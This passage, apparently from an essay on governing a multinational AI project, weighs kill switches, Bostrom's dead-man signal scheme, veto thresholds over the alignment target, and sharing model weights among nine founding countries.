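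The effect of the switches depends on how many founders it takes to use them. If any founder could stop the whole project, all nine would be essential, and the Shapley value would give each an equal share, 20 of a return of 180. The United States would be unlikely to agree to that, since it would pay more than half the costs. A milder version would give each founder some of the chips and the power to destroy only those. A founder with 6 percent of the chips could then threaten only 6 percent of the computing power.

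Bostrom describes a version in which each country regularly sends a signed message to the data centers, which keep running as long as enough messages arrive. If it took six of nine founders to stop the data centers, the United States could carry on with three allies. A temporary halt is a more believable threat than destroying chips, since a member can use it during talks and reverse it afterwards. But the switches in American buildings would work only as long as American technicians left them alone, and the technicians would have five years to look for a way around them.

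A veto protects existing terms, so it suits a member that is happy with the original alignment target. It helps less when a new situation calls for new guidance and the members can't agree on any, because the United States would still run the project from day to day. It also takes four founders to block a decision, so if four object to a change in the alignment target, the United States needs to win over only one. A founder with an empty campus and no other source of chips would be the easiest to persuade, and its weak fallback could therefore deprive its allies of their veto as well.

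Giving each member a working copy of the weights would strengthen its fallback, but every copy would increase the risk of theft. A compromise would be to give members each model when the next one is ready. A departing member would be a generation behind, but if it still had enough chips, it could run the older model for its hospitals, schools and companies while it looked for new partners.
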